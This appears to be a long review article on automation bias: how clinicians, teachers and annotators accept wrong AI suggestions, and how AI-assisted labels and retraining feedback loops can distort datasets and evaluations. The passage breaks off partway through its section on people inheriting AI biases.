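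A newer study by Taib and colleagues, on omission errors, does compare AI-aided with unaided reading. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service assessed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to Sánchez. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that with the AI they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They had apparently taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that they didn't need to look there. As in the earlier experiment, the researchers deliberately included far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

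AI support can still have a net benefit despite results like these. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also covers, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%. If they had been overlooking many cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, more women should have developed symptoms between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Some readers may still have missed cancers they would have found alone, but the system's extra detections at least made up for those misses.

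### Flawed advice from a language model

Unlike a mark on a mammogram, a language model's diagnosis comes with reasons, and people often choose when to ask for it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors could resist bad advice of this sort. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

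Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. The registration entry, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes errors that were subtle but that a trained doctor should be able to identify. Three other physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice:

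| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so if the planted errors had no effect on the three cases without them, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice the average. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

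The model's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Two gaps in the trial matter more. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Every participant had also taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

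### Trainees and experienced clinicians

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests software that ought to make errors easier to spot, because clinicians can see what its suggestions are based on. The software, ADIS, underlines the sentences in a child's records that seem to match the official criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis according to how many criteria it has found. Twenty-one clinicians and medical trainees each judged four real cases, two with the software and two without.

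Overall they were right 57% of the time with ADIS and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The split by experience has attracted more interest:

| | ADIS right | ADIS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 correct | 0 of 4 correct |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 correct | 4 of 6 correct |

The interaction is statistically significant, but the right-hand column contains only ten decisions, and one different answer would have moved the trainees from 0% to 25%. The result is therefore only a hint, though it is consistent with the mammography results. The experienced clinicians' 9 out of 16 may hint at underreliance, because they were often wrong when the software was right.

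The researchers had meant to remove every mention of the diagnosis from the records, but in one case they missed a sentence stating that the child, "River", had autism. ADIS suggested that River did not. Even though the records stated the diagnosis, only two of the six people who saw this suggestion gave the right answer, compared with three of the six who read the same records without it. The numbers are again very small.

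Participants were no less confident when ADIS was wrong (an average of 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2) than when it was right (1.31). A hospital would therefore not have found the bad decisions by asking clinicians to flag the ones they felt unsure about.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

People also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, but some believed it came from an AI and others from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy in both groups to a similar extent. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general weakness in how people take advice.

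The largest recent experiment found that people responded differently to a colleague's errors and an algorithm's, but only for errors in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist stating which of the answer's five parts were correct. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. All of them then gave the exercise their own mark.

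A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. In the harsh version, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark when the mark they were shown was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and region, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the human label. The unadjusted difference is smaller, at 0.20 points, or about 14%.

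In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41 points, so this result alone doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But a combined analysis found that the label mattered significantly more when the mark was too low.

Both effects are small compared with how much the first mark teachers saw influenced them under either label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the checklist more or less spelled out the answer, their marks were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.9 points in the lenient version.

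Goulas and colleagues think a strict mark makes an AI seem competent. In their analysis, ratings of the grader's ability account for 73% of the label's effect in the harsh version. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark, so some may have rated its ability highly to justify having left the mark unchanged. On average, they also rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions, which fits poorly with an explanation based on admiration for the AI.

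The teachers' scepticism did not protect them much either. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. Schools might well choose teachers like these to supervise an AI grader.

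### When people catch the error or gain from the advice

Most of these experiments planted errors in invented tasks, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied unplanned errors in real decisions. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

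The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They did not know that the system had a fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the case. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history. The study can't show that each override was right for the child, but it is good evidence that people doing their normal work can tell some bad recommendations from good ones.

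*Black Box Warning* cites an older study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

Deferring to AI also helps when its advice is good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a White man play the patient, and half saw a Black woman. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, and after each answer they saw or requested advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. Average scores rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 47% to 65% for the White patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black patient.

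Much of the gain came from one question, about where to send the patient. Only 12% of the physicians first chose the emergency department. Many were evidently willing to switch to a better answer, which counts against the idea that doctors stubbornly resist computers.

The trial is less informative about judgement. It randomised which patient each physician saw, but every physician received AI advice, so some of the improvement could have come from answering the question a second time. It also used only one patient story. More importantly, it did not test bad advice, so physicians would have improved whether they weighed each recommendation carefully or accepted every one without thinking.

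Physicians don't always take good advice either. In an earlier trial led by Goh, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

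### Conditions that change how often errors get through

People seem best able to catch a wrong recommendation when they have information the AI lacks or a separate way to check the same facts, because they are then less likely to make errors on the same cases as the AI. The hotline workers had both. The mammogram readers had little to go on when the AI missed a cancer, because they had only the image it had already judged.

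People also defer more to an AI when its output is harder to confirm independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has helped more with detecting cancer than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can inspect a highlighted spot in seconds, whereas checking a well-written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the Greek teachers are a reason not to rely on it too heavily, since they had a checklist and still left much of the error in place.

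People who are more skilled at a task accept wrong AI advice less often, but even very experienced radiologists sometimes accepted it. Familiarity with AI does not seem to have the same effect. The physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even though they had learned about AI's weaknesses, and the teachers who were more confident with technology seemed to defer to AI more.

Timing also matters, because someone who has already committed to an answer at least notices when the AI disagrees. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on research at the university, reports that both clinicians and laypeople were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong among physicians when they first read an explanation written by a language model.

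When an AI recommendation matches a person's own mistake, there is no disagreement to make them reconsider. When Goh and colleagues gave the chest-pain case to an updated ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. In their trial, 62% of the physicians had chosen that same wrong option before seeing any advice. With the updated version, many of them could have received a recommendation that matched their mistake.

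## What happens when people make labels by checking AI suggestions?

A clinician who accepts a wrong AI recommendation affects one patient, but an annotator who accepts a wrong AI label adds the mistake to a dataset. People who later train or test models on that dataset will take the label for a human judgement.

Many datasets are now labelled by *pre-annotation*, in which a model suggests a label for each case and a person (the annotator) approves or changes it. The result is an *AI-assisted label*. Pre-annotation is attractive because it saves time. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that it can cut annotation from weeks to days.

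### How a label loses its history

Suppose a model suggests "healthy" for a scan with a faint lesion. The annotator sees the suggestion alongside the scan. She is unsure, but finds nothing that clearly contradicts the suggestion, so she clicks "accept". The software saves the scan's number, the label "healthy" and her initials. It would have saved the same entry if she had examined the scan without help and been certain, or if she had clicked without looking. A colleague then combines her labels with other people's and publishes them all as the work of radiologists, and nobody can tell which labels began as a model's guess.

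A shared suggestion can also make a majority vote less accurate than a single annotator. Suppose that each of five annotators, working alone, has a 30% chance of missing the lesion, and that their misses are independent. A majority vote then misses it about 16% of the time, which is better than one annotator's 30%. If the wrong suggestion raises each person's chance of missing it to 60%, the majority misses it about 68% of the time, which is worse than one annotator who saw the same suggestion.

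Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which the errors in pre-annotated text were more systematic than the errors of people working alone.

### The same quotes with and without suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much AI suggestions change people's labels. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 online workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each quote and chose which of 20 themes applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

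One group worked without help. The other three saw themes suggested by GPT-4, as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with a second model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

GPT-4's suggestions saved no time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time. These groups reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the comprehension questions hidden among the quotes.

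The majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81–87% with suggestions, depending on the format. Telling people that the list came from an AI did not prevent the shift. All five people endorsed 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 38% when the answers were already highlighted.

This changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. People working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. People who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19, which tied it for second place. A health department planning a campaign could have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

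The experiment can't show which set of labels was better. The themes are open to interpretation, unassisted workers often disagreed about them, and some of the extra labels may mark themes that people had overlooked. But the people who reviewed the suggestions clearly did not check them independently.

### Scoring a model against labels it has influenced

The labels that people make in this way may later serve to test the same model. A common score for such tests is *F1*, which combines two proportions: how many of the model's positive labels are right (precision) and how many of the true positives it finds (recall, another name for sensitivity). It equals:

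F1 = 2 × matches / (positives according to the model + positives according to the annotators)

Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 quotes. Annotators working alone assign it to 10, and 5 of these match the model's. If the annotators see the model's suggestions first, they might accept 10 more of them:

| | Annotators working alone | Annotators who saw the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes with the theme, according to the model | 20 | 20 |
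| Quotes with the theme, according to the annotators | 10 | 20 |
| Matches | 5 | 15 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The model's output is the same in both columns. A rival model that also proposed 20 quotes and matched 5 of the annotators' original 10 would also have scored 0.33 at first. If none of its other proposals were among the 10 that the annotators accepted, it would now score 0.25, and the developer would choose the model that had supplied the suggestions.

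The real scores rose by similar amounts. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against labels people made with its suggestions. The largest increase was from 0.20 to 0.76, for a theme about health education and support. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels it had influenced.

Schroeder and colleagues note that testing a model on labels it has influenced is known to be bad practice, but it happens easily when a team reviews a model's output and then reports how often the reviewers agreed with it. Newer models presumably start closer to people's own labels, which leaves less room for inflated scores, but the errors that remain are still the ones a test is meant to find.

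A test can also make an AI assistant look better than it is when the test's labels are older than the assistant. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI assistant and once without. The X-rays and their labels came from a public collection, and the assistant was trained on other labels from that collection. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' scores rose from 60.4% without the assistant to 65.3% with it.

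A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the collection's labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as borderline, which counts as neither healthy nor diseased. Most of the students' improvement had come from these 23, where seeing the AI's answer moved 116 decisions towards the collection's label and 26 away. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not distinguishable from chance in the main analysis.

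The panel is also an imperfect standard, because its members' separate gradings agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.18). Baltay and colleagues therefore do not say which labels are right. But much of the apparent benefit consisted of students learning the collection's labels for X-rays that experts could not classify.

### Why agreement rises

Teams often judge label quality by how well annotators agree, but this measure also becomes unreliable when everyone starts from the same suggestion. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues (2026) asked three senior eye specialists to outline signs of diabetic eye disease by hand in 51 photographs. Agreement between two specialists, measured as the area both had marked divided by the area at least one had marked, averaged 0.16.

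One of these specialists and two junior colleagues then corrected outlines that an AI had drawn on 16 of the photographs. Agreement was now 0.71. About 90% of the lesion outlines in the final versions came from the AI. The doctors kept 448 of the AI's outlines and changed only four of those.

Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues attribute the small number of corrections to the quality of the AI's outlines. But reviewers who accepted poor outlines would also have made few corrections, so the agreement figure can't show whether the outlines were good. The doctors' changes are more informative. They deleted 37 lesions, but more than one doctor deleted the same lesion in only 9 cases, and no two doctors added the same one. When they judged for themselves, they disagreed much as before.

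They still changed some of the AI's labels, though. It was poor at recognising one rare type of lesion, and they removed 13 of its 14 examples. The senior specialist, who had marked far more haemorrhages than the others when working by hand, again added 20 that the AI had not drawn.

### What changes how much people correct?

Beck and colleagues tested whether the design of the task affects how many wrong suggestions people accept. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

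The experiment varied three things at random. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, to create a good or bad first impression. Some participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

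Participants judged about two-thirds of these suggestions correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Human review in a task like this removes most visible slips but leaves most conceptual mistakes, so the remaining errors are more systematic than the original ones.

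Requiring people to type a correction for each suggestion they rejected made them reject fewer. They accepted more wrong figures, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but also rejected fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. In a dataset where nine in ten suggestions are right, rejecting fewer right ones would matter much more, and the extra step might even improve the labels. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves effort by accepting.

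The bonus had no consistent effect. It may have been too small or too hard to win, and a bonus doesn't give participants knowledge they lack. The first impression made no clear difference either.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about these people could explain the result. Four in seven suggestions were wrong, which also favoured people who tend to reject suggestions.

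The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt.

### What models catch that people miss

People labelling thousands of cases by hand also make mistakes, many of them omissions. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labels short sentences by what they imply about the speaker, so that its app can give each sentence to a suitable character. For example, "My wife is smart" implies an adult. The company started with about 195,000 sentences in 22 languages, which language experts had labelled over a long period.

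Gao and colleagues had annotators relabel up to 3,000 of these sentences in 11 languages, under more detailed guidelines, and compared the results with the original labels. For eight of the nine labels, the original annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label. But they often found only about half of the sentences that a label fit. Models had spotted some of the missed ones, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!"

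The models also made mistakes, which single words tended to trigger. For instance, a model would mark the speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned somebody's mother. To keep such errors from spreading, Gao and colleagues showed annotators the model's answer only after they had recorded their own.

Gao and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which a model and the original annotators disagreed, so the "half" is not an estimate for the whole collection. The new guidelines also changed some definitions, which accounts for some of the apparent oversights.

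Models can also flag the labels most likely to be wrong for scarce experts to check. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did this for a standard test of choosing a word's dictionary sense from context, such as whether "study" means an investigation or the report on it. They ran eight versions of GPT-5.5 on all 4,917 items and flagged the 363 where the answers of at least six versions differed from the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then judged each flagged item separately, without knowing the existing label or the models' answers. A label was changed only if two of them agreed on a different sense.

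The lexicographers changed 211 labels and kept 96. Philippov and colleagues removed the other 56 items because the experts could not agree or found no suitable sense. Reviewing every item would have taken over 13 times as much expert time.

This method has a built-in bias, which Philippov and colleagues acknowledge. Experts could correct a label only where the models' answers differed from it, so any mistake that the models shared with the original annotators remained. The screen also highlighted the senses that the earlier annotators or the models had selected, which may have influenced the experts even though they didn't know where the highlights came from.

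After the corrections, GPT-5.5 gained credit for 190 answers and lost it for 5. Claude Fable 5, which comes from a different company and was not involved in the flagging, gained credit for 177 and lost it for 17. The corrections therefore did not just reproduce one model's quirks, although two models can make the same mistake.

### Measuring the influence

To measure how much suggestions have shaped a dataset, a developer needs to know what each annotator would have answered without them. The most direct method is to record a first answer, show the suggestion, then record the final answer. Baltay and colleagues' software saved all of these for every X-ray, along with the student's confidence before and after seeing the AI's output and the confidence score that the AI displayed. Judged by the collection's labels, seeing the AI's output turned 184 wrong answers into right ones and 59 right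 answers into wrong ones. The researchers could not have counted these changes from the final labels alone.

First answers are not fully independent if people have already learned the model's tendencies from earlier cases, as they did in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment. Comparing these answers with those of people who see no suggestions can reveal this influence. In the X-ray study, students' first answers in the AI session matched the collection's labels 60.4% of the time, the same rate as their answers in the session without AI.

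Labels for the final test need the most protection from the influence of AI suggestions. In *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks for Tumors*, doctors corrected AI-drawn outlines for the 14 training patients, but two expert radiologists outlined the tumours of the 8 test patients from scratch. By contrast, the eye disease labelling system in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* always shows clinicians the AI's answer first. The paper acknowledges the risk of automation bias but leaves the question of how often clinicians confirm wrong labels to future study.

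Labelling everything twice would defeat the purpose of pre-annotation, but a sample can be enough. Slides from a 2026 conference of the NBER, an American economics research organisation, explain how to use a small set of expert labels to estimate the bias in a large set of AI-produced data and then subtract it. The same approach works for AI-assisted labels:

corrected share = share in the full dataset − (assisted share in the sample − independent share in the sample)

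Suppose 9.5% of all AI-assisted labels are positive. In a random sample of cases, 9% of the assisted labels are positive, but people who label the same cases without suggestions mark only 4% as positive, so the estimated bias is 5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 9.5% gives a corrected share of 4.5% for the full dataset, but doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

The method requires the sampled cases to be comparable with the rest, which random selection ensures. Sampling cases where the model and annotator disagree is better for finding errors, but it would give a misleading estimate of how common they are. Philippov and colleagues do not calculate an error rate for their whole test for this reason, even though the lexicographers changed more than half of the labels they reviewed.

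## Do errors grow as people and models keep learning from each other?

AI-assisted labels and decisions often become training data for the next model, which then influences the next round of decisions. This cycle is called a *feedback loop*. An error can return through the data when a developer retrains a model on decisions that the model influenced. It can also return through people, who may learn to make the AI's errors and keep making them when they work without it. Errors can grow through either route, but under some conditions they shrink from one round to the next.

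### What decides the direction

Sühr and colleagues study the route through data with a simple mathematical model. As at their healthcare company described earlier, each new model learns to copy the decisions that people made with the last one. Let *u* be the quality of the model's answers, from 0 to 1. The *collaborative characteristic function* gives the quality of the decisions that people make with such a model:

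quality of decisions = u + improvement made by people

The improvement is negative if people make the answers worse. If the next model copies the decisions exactly, its quality is the same as that of the decisions, so applying the function again gives the result of the next round.

On a graph with the model's quality along the bottom and the quality of decisions up the side, a 45-degree line marks where the two are equal. Where the function lies above that line, the next model is better because people improve on the current one, and where it lies below, the next model is worse. Quality settles at a *stable point*, where the function meets the line.

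The reviewer formula from earlier gives one such function for a yes/no task, where quality is the share of right answers. If reviewers overturn a share *r* of wrong answers and a share *f* of right ones, then:

quality of decisions = u × (1 − f) + (1 − u) × r

Imagine two companies. One has active reviewers, who correct 46% of the model's wrong answers and spoil 4% of its right ones, so the function is 0.5u + 0.46. The other has passive reviewers, who correct 7% and spoil 3%, which gives 0.9u + 0.07:

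| | Active reviewers | Passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| After two rounds | 0.87 | 0.862 |
| After ten rounds | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Stable point | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The company that started with the worse model has the better one after two rounds. The passive reviewers change fewer right answers to wrong ones than the active reviewers do, but they correct so few mistakes that their model's error rate eventually rises from 10% to 30%.

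In these examples the stable point is r / (r + f), however good the first model is. Even a perfect model would fall to 0.92 with the active reviewers, and a model at 0.60 would rise to 0.70 with the passive ones. A real function may be curved and cross the 45-degree line several times. The first model's quality then matters, because a company that starts with too weak a model can get stuck at a poor stable point that a slightly better model would have avoided.

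### Why the company can't tell

A company that doesn't know the ground truth can only check how well each new model matches the latest human decisions. In both examples the match is perfect in every round, even though one model improves and the other gets worse.

Counting how often people change the model's answers doesn't help much either, because a log of changes doesn't show which ones were corrections. Once quality has settled, the active reviewers still change about 7.4% of answers, and half of those changes improve the answer while half make it worse. The passive reviewers change only 4.2%, but their model is wrong 30% of the time, so a manager who took a low rate of changes as a sign of quality would prefer the worse model.

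Exact copying is also a strong assumption, because a classifier might instead give the most common label for each kind of case. Suppose all the first model's mistakes are on scans it treats as the same kind of case, and active reviewers correct 46% of them. The other 54% of the labels are still wrong, so the next model gets all of those scans wrong. If the reviewers had corrected 54%, the next model would get them all right. Small differences in how often people correct a systematic error can therefore determine whether the next model repeats it.

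### An experiment with a known right answer

To estimate the function for a real task, Sühr and colleagues chose the knapsack problem because they could calculate its best answer. In this problem, a person picks from 18 items of different weights and values to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. Of the 1,408 people who completed the study, 1,289 remained in the analysis. Each solved ten problems, with up to three minutes for each. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value.

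People scored 90.9% working alone, 89.4% with the weakest model's suggestions, and 92.6% with the strongest model's. The weakest model scored 72% on its own, while the strongest model's own score was not distinguishable from that of the people it assisted. The estimated function therefore lies above the 45-degree line, where assisted people and the model would score the same, until it meets that line near 92%. A company could apparently start with a poor model and still end up slightly above what people achieve alone.

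The main limitation is that Sühr and colleagues did not run the feedback loop between people and models. They trained their models on optimal solutions instead of participants' answers, and each participant worked with only one model. They inferred the later rounds by joining the six measured points with straight lines. Models trained on human answers might make different mistakes, which people might find harder to correct.

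Answers in this task were also unusually easy to check. Participants could see the total value of their own selection next to the value of the AI's, yet they sometimes submitted the worse of the two. Always choosing the better one would have raised the stable point. A doctor comparing two diagnoses has no such number, so the encouraging result may not carry over to medicine.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

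In a hospital, a prediction can influence what happens to the patient as well as what a doctor writes down. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If doctors trust the prediction and switch to palliative care, the patient may die as a result. The hospital then records a death, and the next model learns from that record that similar patients are likely to die.

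An invented ward shows how misleading the records could become. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die even with full treatment. The model flags 80 of them and also 180 patients who would have survived. In the worst case, doctors withdraw treatment from everyone it flags and all of them die:

| | If everyone had received full treatment | According to the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 |
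| Deaths that the model predicted | 80 (80%) | 260 (93%) |
| Alerts that were right | 80 of 260 (31%) | 260 of 260 (100%) |

The model appears to have become almost perfect because its mistakes have killed people. Hospitals often test a model first in a "silent trial", which hides its predictions from clinicians. Such a trial can't detect this problem because the hidden predictions can't affect treatment.

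Adam and colleagues simulated this feedback loop with about 31,000 hospital records and a model that predicted death within 48 hours and was retrained every year. They assumed that every false alarm was recorded as a death, which is far harsher than real practice. The models became less accurate over time, and how quickly depended on the alert threshold and the type of model, both of which developers choose. Setting the threshold to get the best initial F1 score produced false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter threshold cut this to 9% and gave better results in the long run. When false alarms were common, a large neural network deteriorated faster than a simple statistical model because it could fit the false labels more closely.

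The simulations also included clinicians who prevented some false alarms from becoming labels. A model with a false alarm rate of 20%, half of whose false alarms became labels, degraded less than a model with a rate of 10% and no corrections, although both started with about the same number of false labels. The second model's stricter threshold removed only the false alarms about which it was least certain, while the simulated clinicians also corrected some of the first model's most confident mistakes. Real clinicians might be least willing to overrule a model when it is most confident.

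Automatic searches for the false labels worked poorly. On a separate credit risk dataset, none of the methods tested did better than chance at finding them. In the hospital data, the most effective remedy was a crude one: retraining the model without any of the cases it had flagged.

### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

A correct prediction can corrupt the data too. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the patient recovers, and the record shows an alert but not the harm it predicted. A model trained on that record may learn that similar patients are safe.

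*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, estimated how much this would matter for a system already in use. Since October 2020, that system, CHARTwatch, has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about patients at risk of deteriorating. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next, so the alerts did not affect every patient's care equally.

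The researchers then simulated retraining, using assumptions informed by those 100 alerts. In the scenario closest to the real system, an alert gave a patient a 10% chance of avoiding the bad outcome. Each retraining lowered the model's AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive rounds, so a hospital that checked only the latest update might not notice the overall decline.

Removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the data before retraining seemed to help, but it also removes patients whose alerts really were false alarms. The flagged patients left in the data would all be ones who deteriorated, so the next model would have fewer chances to learn from the previous model's errors.

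Successful treatment can also make a good model appear to be failing. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated an unchanged model whose alerts triggered extra treatment. The more often alerts led to treatment and the better the treatment worked, the worse the model's measured performance became. A hospital that trusted this measurement might retrain or abandon a model that was saving lives.

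Recorded outcomes can therefore make a harmful model look better and a helpful one look worse. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know how the alert changed the patient's care. Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of patients and recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see a prediction, as some annotation software does. But this can't show what would have happened under a different treatment.

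### How much do fresh human labels help?

Many developers also collect data from the internet, where people publish model outputs alongside their own work. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a hypothetical program that tags photographs. Some users accept its tags and others write their own, and the developer later trains a new version on both.

In their example, the photographs show women who work in healthcare, and nothing in them shows whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Two-thirds are nurses. A program that picks the more likely tag calls all of them nurses, like the classifier that answered "sad" every time. If people write half of the new tags and the program writes the rest, about 83% will say "nurse", and that rises to about 97% if people write only a tenth.

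A program that instead tagged a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" would keep the overall share at 67%, but it would be right only about 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the other program. A developer who chose between them on accuracy would therefore choose the one that distorts the data.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Suppose each round adds *m* labels from people and *k* from the model, and that training never adds more than δ to the bias already in the data. Then, however many rounds there are:

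total growth in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Fresh human labels limit the growth in errors because they keep pulling the data back towards where it started. If people supply half of the new labels, the total growth in errors can't exceed twice what one round of training could cause. If they supply a tenth, the limit is ten times.

The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Gender bias grew considerably in a task of labelling people's roles in pictures. Language models that always searched for the most likely wording became more toxic and repetitive over successive rounds, while models that chose words at random according to their probabilities were more stable.

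The proof assumes that the people's labels come from the same source as the original data, unaffected by the model. Labels people make by approving the model's suggestions don't meet that condition.

### People who repeat an AI's errors without it

In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, described earlier, people's first answers drifted towards those of a biased AI. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether this kind of influence continues after people stop using the AI.

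Their participants looked at invented tissue samples, each a square of dots in two colours, and decided whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health. A supposed AI gave the right answer except on samples with one 40/60 mix of colours, where it was always wrong. These samples were harder than most, but people without AI advice classified nearly all of them correctly.

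In the first experiment, 169 students judged 60 samples, including ten that the AI got wrong. Students with AI advice misclassified 2.2 of the ten on average, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase in which some participants lost the AI or gained it. The table gives the share of these difficult samples that each group got wrong:

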